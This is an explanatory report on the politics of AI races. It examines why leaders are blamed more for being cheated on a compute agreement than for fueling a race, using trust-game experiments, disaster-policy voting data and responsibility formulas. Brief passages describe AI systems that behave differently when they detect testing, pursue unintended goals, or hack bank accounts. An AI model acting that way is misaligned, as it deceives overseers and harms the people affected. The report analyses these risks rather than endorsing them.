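# Why being cheated by a rival is blamed more than fueling an AI race

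## The two errors and how blame for them can be compared

In an AI race, states or companies hurry to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals. The most discussed race is between the United States and China. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people, or the superintelligence that might follow it. A government can race by removing rules and steering money and chips to its leading developers, or it can hold back, for instance by capping the computing power anyone may use to train a new system until tests show it is safe.

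A government can make one of two mistakes, depending on its rival. It can hold back while the rival cheats, or it can race and set off a contest that the rival would have been glad to avoid. Leaders may face more political punishment for one mistake than for the other. If they expect to be punished for being cheated but not for fueling a race, they have a personal reason to race even where restraint would serve their country better.

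### The table

Suppose each side can commit to holding back. A rival complies if it keeps the commitment as long as the other side does. It defects if it breaks the commitment while the other side keeps it.

| | The rival would comply | The rival would defect |
|---|---|---|
| The government holds back | Mutual restraint | Trust error |
| The government races | Racing error | A race that restraint would not have prevented |

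A government commits the trust error when it holds back on AI in reliance on a rival that then secretly breaks its commitment. Imagine that Washington and Beijing agree on a ceiling for the computation that goes into training any one system. American developers stop at the ceiling. The Chinese government spreads 200,000 AI chips over forty undeclared sites, links them and trains a system far beyond it. Two years later a whistleblower reveals the programme, and by then China has cyber weapons that American defences cannot stop. (The roles could just as well be reversed.)

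This story is technically plausible. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect only sites above about 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They also note that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips worldwide have no known owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites of about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. A cheating state could get the chips by diverting them from declared data centres or by stockpiling chips that have no monitoring hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe both routes, among others, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and expect national intelligence agencies to look for such violations.

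A leader makes the racing error by speeding up AI development when the rival would have held back if the leader had. Suppose Beijing sincerely offers the same ceiling. The White House takes the offer for a trick, refuses, and tells American developers to go as fast as they can. China responds with a crash programme. A year later, an American developer releases a system for managing power grids after cutting its testing short. The system pursues its targets in a way its makers never intended, and several states lose electricity in winter. We can call this an error only if we know what would have happened had the leader chosen otherwise.

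People who favour racing may deny that the lower left cell, where a government races against a restrained rival, holds a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the view they oppose as a table of payoffs in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, and a government that races against a restrained rival gets 4 instead of 3. It gains this only if the rival keeps holding back. If a rival that would have held back starts racing in response, both get 2 when they could have had 3.

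The payoffs are also in dispute. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it can count on the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calculates when that is true. It expresses the harm from losing control of a superintelligence as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and it assumes that a state that wins by racing runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the paper's scale), its formulas give two thresholds, about 1.6 and about 8.9. If the harm is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, racing is the better choice even against a state that pauses. Above 8.9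 times, pausing is better even against a state that races. Between the two thresholds, a government does best by matching its rival, so both errors in the table are real errors.

### How hurry does damage

Race harm is damage that becomes more likely when rivals rush. It includes unsafe deployment, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and military escalation.

Unsafe deployment is the simplest of these. Testing takes time and staff, so a developer under orders to win will do less of it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines acceleration so that a country can always go faster by moving resources away from reducing risk.

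Systems that act against their developers' intentions are harder to catch, because good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what a system will do later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, and some of those goals may show only after release. Leading systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Finding such faults takes research, and a race leaves less time for it and discourages rivals from working on it together.

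Escalation works through fear. Faster military AI leaves commanders less time to decide in a crisis, and because nobody can count AI capability like missiles, two sides may both go to war expecting to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI able to locate submarines and missile launchers would make a nuclear power doubt that it could still retaliate after a first strike. Even the impression that a rival has such AI might be enough. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from finding these weapons, but they reply that an unfounded fear can still make a state quick to strike.

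The same fear explains how one government's hurry can start a race. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), foreign governments may worry that the United States would use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their countries' survival. A government that believes this has strong reasons to catch up, even if it had not planned to race.

A trust error can also lead to race harm. A state that secretly breaks an agreement is in a hurry and has to hide its work from outside inspectors. If it loses control of its AI system, the damage could spread beyond its borders.

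### Harm, likelihood and punishment

Three questions about the two errors are easily confused: which does more harm, which is more likely, and which brings a leader more blame. An official who says that Beijing would cheat on any agreement is making a claim only about likelihood.

Abraham and colleagues built a model that helps with the question of harm. In it, the country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff A, and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If one country accelerates and the other keeps its normal pace, the slower one still has a chance x of arriving first, where x is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which stands for catastrophe of any kind.

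Consider a government that held back while its rival accelerated. By accelerating too it would have raised its chance of coming first from x to one half, so its mistake cost it (0.5 − x)(A − B). The cost c drops out, because the rival's acceleration had already brought it on. Now consider a government that accelerated and thereby drew a willing partner into a race. Each side still has an even chance of coming first, as it would have had under mutual restraint, and the whole loss is c. It follows that the racing error does more harm whenever

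c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the trust error causes a loss of 2. The racing error is worse than the trust error if c is 3, but less bad if c is 1. Nobody has measured c, so the model shows what the two camps disagree about but doesn't settle the disagreement.

There is little evidence about how likely each error is, and it points both ways. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for the wider economy. Rendall and colleagues also find that China is not obviously racing to superintelligence, at least publicly, though they think it could be goaded into doing so. If they are right, the racing error is a real danger. But the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues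 that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. Scher and Thiergart think there is a substantial risk that an AI agreement would be broken, whoever signs it, because some parties may see a strategic benefit in breaking it.

These sources mostly address different questions. What China wants from AI today is a separate question from whether it would keep a promise about AI later, when the technology may look more valuable. How a country behaves under trade agreements is also only a rough guide to how it would behave under an arms agreement, since it might itself fear what it has promised not to build.

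Models of AI races are least informative about punishment, because they treat each country as a single player with a single interest. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation. An American administration also competes at home to keep the presidency, on a four-year cycle, which can favour short-term decisions against the country's long-term interest. The answer to this third question could therefore be the reverse of the answer to the first, since racing might do more damage and still be the safer choice for the person who makes it.

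### The claim and a way to take it apart

Accountability here means the political damage a leader suffers for a decision, such as lost votes, lost office, a hostile inquiry or lost allies. It is distinct from moral responsibility, which a leader can bear without suffering any such damage. The claim is that, for equal harm, a leader suffers more political damage for the trust error than for the racing error, a difference called the blame asymmetry.

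The words "for equal harm" make the claim testable. Without them, someone could compare a president ruined by a lost war with one who survived a minor accident, which would prove nothing because the harms differ in size. Suppose instead that a cyberattack kills 2,000 Americans. In one case, the attacker is a Chinese AI system built in breach of an agreement that the president signed and trusted. In the other, it is an American system released too early in a race that the president had no need to start. The claim is true only if the president loses more politically in the first case.

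A simple product helps to locate where such a difference could come from:

penalty = harm × chance that the public sees the harm in time × chance that it traces the harm to the leader × severity of judgement

This is an aid to explanation, not an established model. Multiplying the last three factors gives the blame share, which is the fraction of a harm that returns to the leader as a political penalty. The claim is then that the blame share is larger for the trust error.

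"In time" means while the leader still has something to lose. If the damage surfaces twenty years later, a retired president can lose little beyond reputation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats strategic defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and the danger from AI with the wrong goals as a future one, which would make the trust error more visible. But a hidden programme may stay hidden for years, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that the effects may not be evident until a deployment causes harm or gives one side an unfair advantage.

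Attribution means tracing a harm to a particular person's decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race rewards secrecy, which conflicts with public accountability, so a leader who races may also make it harder for others to work out who decided what.

Severity is how harshly people judge a decision once they know about the harm and who made the decision. It runs from 0, where the public assigns the leader no blame, to 1, where it holds the leader fully accountable for the harm.

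Because the factors multiply, modest differences in each can produce a large difference in blame. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for one error the public has a 50 per cent chance of seeing the harm in time and a 40 per cent chance of tracing it to the leader, and that severity is 0.5. The blame share is then 0.10. Raising each factor by half, to 0.75, 0.6 and 0.75, brings the blame share to about 0.34, more than three times as large. Betrayal could draw more blame even if one of the factors is lower for it. But if betrayal is judged much more harshly and comes to light only half as often, the two differences may roughly cancel.

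The product is inaccurate when the harm is very large or has not yet happened. It makes the penalty grow in proportion to the harm, but a leader can lose office only once, so past some point a bigger disaster adds little to the penalty. If humanity went extinct, no electorate would remain to punish anyone. A leader whom a rival has publicly fooled may also lose votes before anyone is harmed, and the formula includes that loss only if the humiliation itself counts as harm.

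## What the public gets to see after each error

Both errors can end in harm that everyone notices, but the trust error is easier to recognise. The blackout in the earlier example of a racing error would lead the news for weeks, yet viewers could not tell that the White House was wrong to refuse Beijing's offer, because that depends on what China would have done if Washington had accepted. In the case of the trust error, once a whistleblower has revealed forty hidden sites, anyone can see that the president relied on a promise and that China broke it.

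A government that races therefore never learns whether its rival would have complied, and what it sees afterwards may mislead it. In the example, China answers the refusal with a crash programme, as it would whether it had always meant to race or had wanted restraint until Washington refused. American voters could easily take the programme as proof that China had always meant to race. In *Trust as a personal resource*, the psychologists Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues describe a similar loop between individuals, in which a person who is distrusted may see no reason to be trustworthy.

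### Learning only from trust

Feedback is asymmetric when people find out whether someone was trustworthy only if they trusted that person. Psychologists study this with the trust game. In one version, an anonymous player gets $10 and can keep it or send it to a stranger. If she sends it, the sum grows to $40, and the stranger either splits it evenly or keeps everything. A selfish stranger would keep it, so a player who expects selfishness should never send the money. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that about 75 per cent of people share, and that players underestimate that figure by 20 to 30 per cent. The researchers ran the game in 51 seminars with senior managers of an international bank, and every group underestimated how many people would share by at least 15 per cent.

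In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested whether asymmetric feedback explains this pessimism. Participants watched 56 short videos of other people and decided after each one whether to trust that person with money. One group never learned how anyone had behaved. A second group learned only how the people they trusted had behaved, as happens in ordinary life. A third group found out every time, even when they had turned the person down. All participants estimated the share of trustworthy people before and after watching the videos.

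PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, by the psychologist Jeremy Dean, summarises a study in which 120 participants made decisions about whether to hand over €7.50, which could grow to €30. They expected 52 per cent of the people in the videos to share, and 80 per cent did. With full feedback, participants raised their estimate to 71 per cent and handed over the money about 70 per cent of the time. The other two groups did not notice that they had been too cynical. Paying people for accurate estimates did not correct their pessimism either.

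Full feedback shrank the bias, as the original abstract says, with the gap falling from 28 percentage points to 9. In their later account, however, Fetchenhauer and colleagues write that the bias vanished.

Uneven feedback favours caution even where most partners are cheats. Someone who trusts too readily loses money and learns from it, but someone who trusts too rarely gets no signal of the money they lose, so the mistake can last indefinitely.

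Missing feedback probably accounts for a good deal of the cynicism in this experiment. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* describes another explanation, that people underestimate others to protect themselves against misplaced trust. That may be part of the reason, but such a habit should not have weakened so much once people had better information.

The experiment differs greatly from real arms negotiations. A government negotiates few major arms agreements, so it has far fewer than 56 rounds to learn from, but its diplomats and spies may tell it something about a rival it has turned down. The participants were also learning from their own choices, while voters judge a choice that somebody else made.

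Strangers in a laboratory also trust more than their own beliefs would justify, which gives them more chances to learn. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, reports a study in which players put the chance of getting money back at 45 per cent on average. The odds they demanded in an ordinary gamble implied that only 30 per cent of them should have trusted, yet 64 per cent did. Dunning and his colleagues think people are reluctant to insult a stranger by doubting his character.

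That reluctance may not extend to rivals. The same authors gave students a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma, which had the same payoffs but made both players choose at the same time. In two studies, 63 and 56 per cent trusted the other player in the trust game, but only 31 and 36 per cent cooperated in the dilemma. Other respondents likened the dilemma to poker or chess, and the trust game to doing someone a favour. If governments see an AI race as something like poker, they will refuse more offers and learn less about the rivals they refuse.

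### One hundred proposals

To calculate the effect on a public record, suppose rivals propose 100 agreements to hold back on AI and would honour 60 of them. Leaders cannot tell which ones, so they accept 40 at random. In the other 60 cases, they refuse and race.

| | The rival would comply | The rival would defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders accept | 24 | 16 trust errors | 40 |
| Leaders refuse and race | 36 racing errors | 24 | 60 |
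| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

If all cheating comes to light, the public learns of 16 trust errors but none of the 36 racing errors that leaders made.

A statistician could still work out that racing errors occurred. Rivals kept 24 of the 40 accepted agreements, and because leaders accepted or refused at random, about the same share of the refused offers, 60 per cent, must have been sincere. But the statistician could not tell which ones. A parliamentary inquiry needs a specific leader's refusal to examine, and each of the 60 leaders who refused can plausibly claim to have turned down a cheat.

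Even this estimate assumes that leaders accept offers at random, but real leaders pick the offers that look safest. Suppose they choose well and rivals keep 32 of the 40 accepted agreements. Then 28 of the refused offers were sincere. The statistician, seeing that rivals kept 80 per cent of their promises, would estimate that 48 were sincere. A defender of the leaders would put the number near zero, because the leaders had already picked out the honest offers, and the public could not tell from the record who was right.

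This gives a cautious leader a simple way to look good. If leaders refuse all 100 proposals, they make 60 racing errors and have a spotless record. If they accept all 100, they make 40 trust errors, fewer in total, and the public can count every one of them. (These are numbers of errors, not amounts of harm.)

### Delayed drugs and unbuilt levees

Drug regulators can make a similar pair of mistakes. If a regulator approves a drug that damages the heart, doctors report the cases, families sue and newspapers print the names of the dead. If it instead takes two years too long to approve a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year, 2,000 people die of a disease they already had, and few of their relatives will think of the regulator.

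The harm from delaying a drug is easier to see than the harm from missing an AI agreement. Clinical trials compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, so once the benefit is known, anyone can estimate the harm by multiplying that benefit by the length of the delay. No trial can show what would have happened if Washington had accepted a Chinese offer it refused. Patients also know what they are waiting for. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the US Food and Drug Administration's headquarters to demand faster access to new treatments. An AI agreement that was never made has no similar group behind it, because the people it would have protected don't know who they are.

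In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, which comes after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They looked at changes within each county and allowed for national swings, so permanent differences between counties could not produce the result.

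Each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over the longer run, after allowing for interest and for defences wearing out. Yet this spending had an estimated effect close to zero on the vote for the president's party. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per resident, by contrast, won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000 of relief. In line with these incentives, Washington spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

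One explanation Healy and Malhotra offer is that voters cannot see what would have happened without preventive measures. A family whose house stays dry doesn't know how high the water would have risen without the levee. By analogy, a president who negotiates mutual restraint on AI may get no credit for accidents that never happen, while one who races and then sends generous aid to the victims of an AI accident might gain votes.

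But the study supports this explanation less strongly than it first appears to. Healy and Malhotra did not directly test whether voters undervalue prevention because they never see the disasters it averts. Their best-supported finding is that voters rewarded relief only when it reached individuals as direct payments. Voters gave no measurable credit for collective relief such as clearing debris, even though anybody in the county could see it. Their apparent indifference to prevention may therefore partly reflect a preference for direct payments. The data could not separate these two explanations for preparedness spending, because only 0.4 per cent of it went to individuals.

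After a disaster, the public can also see the value of prevention for a while. Late in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, 2 per cent of the city's voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but the fall is too steep for that to explain all of it. A large AI accident might likewise make restraint popular, and a leader who had refused an agreement shortly before would then be more open to blame than usual.

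Voters may also value prevention more than politicians believe. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research from 2022 by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically expect the public to prefer help after a disaster and underrate the public's interest in preparation. If this carries over to AI, fueling a race might hurt a leader politically more than advisers assume, but their assumption would still shape the decision.

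### When cheating leaves a date

This section has so far assumed that the cheating is discovered. With AI, cheating is often harder to document than it seems, even though there is a signed text and a day on which the rival went over the limit. The Soviet Union concealed its biological weapons programme for years after signing a ban on such weapons, and AI training requires nothing as distinctive as a stock of anthrax.

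*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says inspectors must check that a state's declared computing is what the state claims it is, and that the state is not using large amounts of undeclared computing. The paper describes six largely independent ways of doing this: security features built into AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. A determined state could probably get around the chip features and the devices until researchers solve a list of open problems. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready, and how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

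Inspections of declared sites can lead to long arguments. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors would struggle to tell from power consumption what a chip is doing, especially if its owner wants to mislead them. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the work they can confirm and show that too little computing time is left for a forbidden training run. Suppose a declared site runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, a total of 216 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent, the remaining 10.8 million chip-hours are enough to keep 5,000 chips busy for the whole period. Twenty such sites would leave room for as much hidden work as one entire site can do. Experts reading the same meters could disagree about whether the remainder is measurement error or a secret programme.

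How clear a date the public gets thus depends on how the rival cheats.

| What the rival does | What outsiders could learn | How clear the date is |
|---|---|---|
| Expels inspectors or blocks their access | The refusal itself | Exact |
| Removes chips from a declared site | A shortfall at the next count | Somewhere between two inspections |
| Builds a secret data centre | A leak or an intelligence report | Clear for the discovery, often vague for the start |
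| Runs forbidden training at a declared site | Readings that do not quite add up | Disputed, unless inspectors can repeat the work |
| Spreads training over many small hidden sites | Perhaps nothing until someone uses the system | Possibly none |
| Finds a method that needs less computing power | A stronger system below the ceiling | None, because the rival broke no rule |

Negotiators can write an agreement so that a violation has a clear date. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could define refusing to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself, and that other states could presume the worst from a refusal, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The public would then know the day of the violation, even if nobody ever found the forbidden system. A rival that intends to cheat will prefer a method from the lower half of the table.

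The last row is awkward because a limit on computing power is only a proxy for a limit on dangerous ability, which is why Scher and Thiergart count better training methods among the core difficulties of verification. A rival could comply fully with the agreement and still reach the ability it was meant to prevent. Voters might still feel cheated, and the leader who signed would struggle to explain that the other side had complied.

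A government may discover cheating without the public finding out. Intelligence agencies may keep a finding secret to protect a source, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that third parties find it harder to check their claims. The leader who trusted the rival also has a personal reason to call doubtful evidence inconclusive.

These complications change the count from the hundred proposals. Suppose the public learns of only half of the 16 trust errors, and ambiguous readings make it wrongly believe that rivals broke 3 of the 24 agreements they kept. The public then counts 11 betrayals, 8 real and 3 imaginary, and still counts no racing errors. Poor detection narrows the gap between the two counts but does not reverse it, and false alarms widen it again.

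The gap can close only if racing errors become visible. A defecting official could reveal the rival's true intentions, or the rival's archives could open, though usually long after the leader who refused its offer has left office. The rival could provide better evidence at the time of the offer. If Beijing invited foreign inspectors into its data centres before Washington had decided, or signed the same limits with other countries and kept to them, American voters would have concrete evidence against a president who refused. That evidence would not prove the refusal was a mistake, since China might have cheated later. Where several countries are racing, it also would not show whose refusal mattered most.

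## Tracing the harm to one leader

In a crowded race, every leader can say that the disaster would have happened even without her. This excuse relies on the usual way of finding a cause, which is to ask whether the harm would have happened but for what the person did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this but-for test is by far the dominant test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and injury law.

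The test easily identifies a president who trusted a cheating rival. If he had refused to hold back, American defences might have kept up with Chinese cyber weapons and stopped the attack. Suppose instead that five countries hurry, and each releases a carelessly tested AI system that could bring down the world's payment networks by itself. If any one of them had held back, the other four would still have caused the collapse. The test identifies none of the five, because no single country's hurry was necessary for the collapse.

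Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) illustrates it with a siege in London, where three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, any of which could have killed him. Each marksman could truthfully say that the man would have died anyway.

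Courts don't accept this excuse from wrongdoers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts hold each culpable person liable if that person's act alone would have been enough to cause the harm. But when several people neglect a duty to prevent the same harm, and any one failure would have been enough for it to happen, courts mostly hold nobody liable. If the public thinks similarly, a leader who turned down an agreement is blamed less when people see the refusal as a failure to prevent a race than when they see it as an act of racing.

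### Counting the changes

Instead of a yes or no, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a degree of responsibility, which measures from 0 to 1 how close one party's choice came to deciding an outcome:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's choice alone. A party that did not cause the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six majority voters could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of 1.

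In the race among five countries, four others would have to hold back before one leader's choice decided whether the payment networks collapsed, so k is 4 and each leader scores 1/5. The loss from a betrayal requires a leader who trusts and a rival who cheats. If the leader had not trusted, there would have been no loss, so k is 0 and the leader scores 1.

| Case | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility |
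|---|---|---|
| One of five racers, each enough to cause the disaster | 4 | 1/5 |
| One of two racers, each enough to cause the disaster | 1 | 1/2 |
| A racer whose only rival would have held back | 0 | 1 |
| A leader whose trust was necessary for the loss | 0 | 1 |

A racing leader gets a low score only if others would have raced regardless. In a contest between two countries, the racing error means racing against a rival that would have held back, so the leader who made it scores 1, the same as the leader who was cheated. The formula therefore gives no reason to blame the two differently. Their scores differ when there are many competitors, or when the public believes the other side would have raced anyway.

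The trusting leader's score also depends on the assumption that racing would have prevented the loss. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, if the slower side has a one in four chance of winning, as in the earlier example, a government that holds back while its rival accelerates comes second 75 per cent of the time. If it accelerates too, that falls to 50 per cent. Assuming that speed never turns a win into a defeat, racing would have prevented only a third of the defeats. In the rest, the trust made no difference, so the leader's degree of responsibility is 0. A president could use this argument in his defence, but he would have to persuade voters that the country was going to lose anyway.

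### What the leader believed beforehand

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, because people can cause harm that they had no reason to expect. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the other nine have 0. But each marksman thought there was a one in ten chance that his own rifle was loaded, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting, averaged over the situations they thought possible.

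The degree of blame depends heavily on which beliefs go into this average. If a doctor gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing of its side effects, his degree of blame is 0 by his own beliefs at the time. A lawyer might reply that the side effects were well documented, so the court should use what the doctor ought to have believed. Chockler and Halpern add that the doctor's beliefs after the death would probably give a higher score, and that legal theories have considered all three sets of beliefs relevant.

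The table applies this to the two leaders, using invented percentages. For the trusting leader, the chance of harm is the chance that the rival will cheat and do damage as a result. For the racer, it is the chance that rushing will lead to a disaster that any of the five could cause alone.

| Whose beliefs | Chance of harm | Blame of the trusting leader | Blame of one of five racers |
|---|---|---|---|
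| The leader's own before the decision | 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Those the leader should have formed from warnings | 60% | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Those of the public after the harm | 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 |

By this measure, a president who had good evidence that Beijing would comply is hardly to blame for being cheated. But voters know that Beijing cheated, and if they judge him with that knowledge, his blame rises tenfold. Hindsight adds less to a leader's blame in a two-country race, because a disaster doesn't reveal whether the other country would have held back.

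The definition leaves out the leader's intentions and what else the leader could have done. Chockler and Halpern say that President Truman was partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly requires considering his alternatives.

### How people divide responsibility in groups

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people's judgments match the formula's predictions. In an early experiment that Lagnado and colleagues describe, each participant played in a team of four, with three imaginary teammates, and estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure. Participants then rated how responsible each player was for the team's win or loss on a scale from 0 to 10. They gave each player a lower rating when more players had each done enough to cause the result. The formula explained the ratings better than a plain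 but-for test.

A simpler theory, that people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed, could also explain that pattern. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, designed games that could distinguish the two theories. Some teammates were complements, meaning both had to succeed, and others were substitutes, meaning one success was enough. A player who failed got more blame if a complement had succeeded than if a substitute had, although the number of failures was the same. Countries in a race are complements, because preventing a disaster takes restraint from all of them. If everyone else holds back, the one country that races should draw more blame.

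Lagnado and colleagues ran a new experiment with 40 people recruited online. Participants judged teams of game show contestants who had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times before a deadline. Teams varied in size and rules, and participants used a slider to rate how responsible one player, A, was for the team's result. When the rules stayed the same and only the other players' results varied, the ratings followed the order the formula predicted. Player A's average rating was 48 when two other results would have had to change to make A's decisive, 58 when one would have had to change, and 82 and 90 in two cases where A's result was already decisive.

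But people reversed the formula's ranking when they compared teams playing under different rules. Suppose that all four members of a team fail. If one success would have been enough, each player could have won the game alone, and the formula gives each a responsibility of 1. If all four had to succeed, three other results would have to change before player A's could affect the outcome, and the formula gives each player 1/4. Participants held A more responsible in the team where everyone had to succeed.

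This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people find it easier to blame a trusting leader. Preventing a race disaster is like the game that everyone must win, because every country has to show restraint. Either side alone can prevent the loss from a betrayal, the leader by refusing to trust or the rival by keeping its word. If people judged leaders as they judged these players, they would blame the racer more than the truster, even though the racer has the lower score.

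Lagnado and colleagues explain the reversal by criticality, or how important a player seems to the team before anyone has acted. A player seems critical when no teammate could make up for their failure. In two cases where the formula gave player A 1/2, the average rating was 25 when A was less critical and 66 when A was more critical. A model that combined criticality with the formula fitted the ratings much better than the formula alone, with a correlation of 0.90 rather than 0.77.

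Still, the reversal may not carry over to governments. Participants knew the exact rules, and the players were teammates who wanted the same result, so a player who failed could reasonably have counted on the others. Few American voters would count on the Chinese government to protect their power grid. If they see that government as a danger rather than a partner, their own president looks like the only one protecting the grid, and therefore fully critical. In a race, by contrast, voters may not know that restraint by their own country could have made a difference.

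People's sense of what is normal could strengthen this effect. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a later definition of causation that takes normality into account, because normality is well known to influence what people call a cause. If every country is racing, one more racer hardly stands out, but a leader who trusted an adversary does. The effect would reverse if most countries had signed an agreement and one had refused.

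### The problem of many hands

So far this report has treated each country as one person. Blaming a leader also requires tracing responsibility through ministers, officials, legislators and companies. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Because many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejected always holding the person at the top responsible, since that person may have known or controlled very little. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because then no official has to answer for anything in particular. He wanted to judge each official by their own contribution, and to allow for ignorance and compulsion.

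Many people contributed to the blackout in the earlier example of a racing error. The president told developers to hurry, Congress repealed a testing rule, a company's board set the release date, engineers skipped a test and a power company bought the system. Each of them can blame the others. The company can also say that it was already racing its competitors for customers and would have cut the testing without any order from the White House.

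People may also blame the machine. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a case in which a user told an AI system to make money and the system did so by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI system's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. An AI system that pursues its targets in an unintended way could similarly draw attention away from the government that hurried its release.

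An agreement with a rival also involves many people, but the president signs it. Approving a treaty takes two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote and 80 approve, 13 others would have to switch before one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/14. The president's is 1, because refusing to sign would have prevented the treaty however the senators voted. Kun notes in *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) that holding someone to account usually starts with asking them for an explanation. A committee investigating a broken treaty knows whom to ask first, but in a race it would have to work out whose decision to investigate before questioning anyone.

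A leader can be responsible for a harm even when many other people helped cause it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) considers a nuclear launch in which the president authorises the strike and two officers turn their keys. Any one of them could have prevented the launch by refusing, so none is less responsible because the others took part. The involvement of others reduces a leader's responsibility only if someone else would have done the same thing in his place, so it matters whether the company would have cut its testing anyway.

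### The rival's own wrong

The cheating rival also has a degree of responsibility of 1, and it acted on purpose. One could object that the public will blame Beijing and pity the president it deceived.

Legal tradition supports the objection. Chockler and Halpern discuss an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré in which one man throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken near a forest. The fire is about to go out when another man deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only the second man caused the forest fire. By the same reasoning, the president is like the first man and Beijing is like the second, so only Beijing caused the harm.

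The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions under which a later wrongdoer breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and a harm. He must act after the earlier act, contribute significantly to the harm, and do so voluntarily and with great guilt, usually on purpose or at least recklessly. He must also be a responsible agent whose motive did not come from the earlier actor. A state that secretly trains a forbidden AI system meets most of these conditions. Arguably, though, its motive came partly from the United States, because American restraint makes cheating more rewarding. And if its programme began before the signing, it does not meet the condition of acting later.

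The same conditions give less of an excuse to a leader who races. After his order and before the blackout, a company cut its testing short. If the company was merely careless, that does not break the causal chain from his order to the blackout, and if it hurried because he told it to, its motive came from him. A court that applied these rules to politics would excuse the trusting leader more readily than the racing one, which is the opposite of the claim.

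Voters are free to judge differently, and they might still have good reason to blame the president. After a betrayal, the president is the only wrongdoer they can hold to account, because they cannot vote the Chinese government out of office. American injury law has a comparable rule. If two people break something worth $100 and one of them has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other.

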